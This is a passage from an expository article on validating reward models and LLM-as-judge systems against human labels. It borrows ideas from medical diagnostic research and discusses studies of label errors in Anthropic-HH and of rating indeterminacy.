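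Human labels are the most direct reference because the experiment is meant to predict human preferences. People have not learned from the gold model's labels, and their careless mistakes are unlikely to favour one method consistently. But length and formatting can sway people too, so their labels can still be biased.

### Panels of people

When no good test exists, a panel of doctors can study each patient's records and agree on a diagnosis. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013) notes that such panels are common but that there is little guidance on how to run them.

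Rutjes and colleagues note that a forceful member can dominate a meeting, so some panels use the Delphi procedure, which collects opinions anonymously. They report that most experts advise hiding the index test's result from the panel, because seeing it can lead to incorporation bias. Alternatively, the panel can decide without the result, then see it and have a chance to revise the decision.

Teams that use human judges can copy most of this. They can hide which method wrote each response and its gold-model score, and have each person decide alone. The two-stage approach could also help with technical answers. A person might first choose a response, then see a possible error that the gold model flagged, and choose again. Recording both choices would show how much the gold model influenced the result.

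Some medical panels discuss only the patients on whom their members initially disagree. This saves time, but it has the same flaw as discrepant analysis, because a mistake that every member makes never comes up for discussion.

Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, studied ratings of classroom teaching, on which even expert raters were very unreliable. By the usual measures, some language models trained for this task looked better than human raters. When Hardy used methods that allow for errors in the human labels, he found the models relied on misleading patterns, and both models and people showed racial biases. A model that learns a bias from its human labels scores better for it when researchers test it against similar labels.

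### Using reward models to check human labels

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, reversed the usual check and used gold models to look for mistakes in human labels. They took eight high-scoring reward models from the RewardBench benchmark and compared their choices with the labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of human choices between an assistant's responses:

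| Reward models that agreed with the human label | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 37.1% |

On over 25% of pairs, most of the committee therefore scored the response the human had rejected higher. Some of these human labels look like plain mistakes. For example, when a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the labeller preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys, which all eight reward models scored higher.

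But the committee also makes mistakes, and its members' errors are not independent, so 25% is not an estimate of the human error rate. The eight models were unanimous on 44% of pairs. Independent judges with 90% accuracy would be unanimous about as often, but they would split four against four on only about 0.5% of pairs, while the real committee did so on more than 5%. Wrong human labels can't explain this difference, because they don't affect how often the models split evenly. The models probably found the same pairs difficult. They may also share biases, since such models, according to Yeh and colleagues, typically learn from datasets like UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4.

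The team also had three people relabel 40 pairs from each of the four groups. These included pairs on which all eight models agreed with the label, so the check avoids the main flaw of discrepant analysis. The new annotators agreed with the original label more often when more reward models had agreed with it, so the committee's votes are useful evidence of which labels are wrong. But with only 40 pairs per group, any percentage has a margin of error of up to about 15 points.

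Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the dataset automatically and trained a Llama 3 model on the result. In 77% of comparisons, GPT-4 judged its responses as good as or better than those of a model trained on the original data. This is encouraging, but a committee influenced by GPT-4's labels may share GPT-4's preferences. Human judgments of the two models would show how much of the gain is real.

### When more than one answer is defensible

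The new annotators also explained their choices, and their explanations suggest that much of the disagreement doesn't come from mistakes. Where the committee had unanimously rejected the original label and the new annotators did too, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of cases to mislabelling. Where the new annotators disagreed with one another, mislabelling accounted for only 2% of cases. Almost all the rest came from differences in taste, criteria or standards for what counts as good enough. The annotators could also mark both responses as good or both as bad, whereas a reward model always has to favour one.

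Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which one person may consider more than one rating reasonable. Most rating tasks make people choose only one. Guerdan and colleagues would instead ask people to select every rating they consider reasonable, and they call the selected ratings a response set.

They prove that the response sets can't be recovered from forced choices unless people have instructions for what to do when several ratings seem reasonable. For example, suppose 60% of people choose response A over response B. That could mean 60% think A is better and 40% think B is, or that 20% think A is better and the other 80% would accept either and pick at random. The forced choices look the same in both cases, however many people take part.

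Forcing a choice between two acceptable responses affects how accurate a judge appears. Suppose that on 20% of pairs, everyone would accept either response, but when forced to choose, people pick the shorter one and the gold model picks the longer one. The gold model then agrees with people on at most 80% of pairs, even if it never prefers a response that people would reject. Forced choices can also distort a comparison of methods. If people split evenly on those pairs but the gold model always picks the method with longer answers, that method's win rate rises by ten percentage points, even though the gold model makes no clear mistake on any pair.

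In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced choices could select one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen using response sets. On a task about toxic comments, Mistral Small was the best judge by their measure but second to last by the usual one.

The original raters had given only forced choices, so the toxicity result depends on an assumption about how often a rater who didn't call a comment toxic would still have accepted that label. In an earlier version of the analysis, which compared five judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the most consistent decisions when this rate was 20% or less, and Mistral Small did when it was 30% or more.

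One remedy is to add an option such as "both are acceptable" and tell people when to use it. In the earlier version's simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. With this option, a team could report ties separately and count a gold model's choice as wrong only when people would reject it.

Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires a true status for every item, such as whether a patient has an infection. When people's preferences differ, researchers have to define that status, and their definition can determine which method wins. Suppose 90% of people prefer method A's response to the baseline's on half of the prompts, and 40% do on the other half. On every prompt, 55% prefer method B's response to the baseline's. If the target is the choice of a randomly selected person, A has a true win rate of 65% and B has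 55%. If the target is the majority's choice on each prompt, A wins on 50% of prompts and B on all of them. A gold model that predicts individual choices well could therefore rank the methods correctly for one target and incorrectly for the other.
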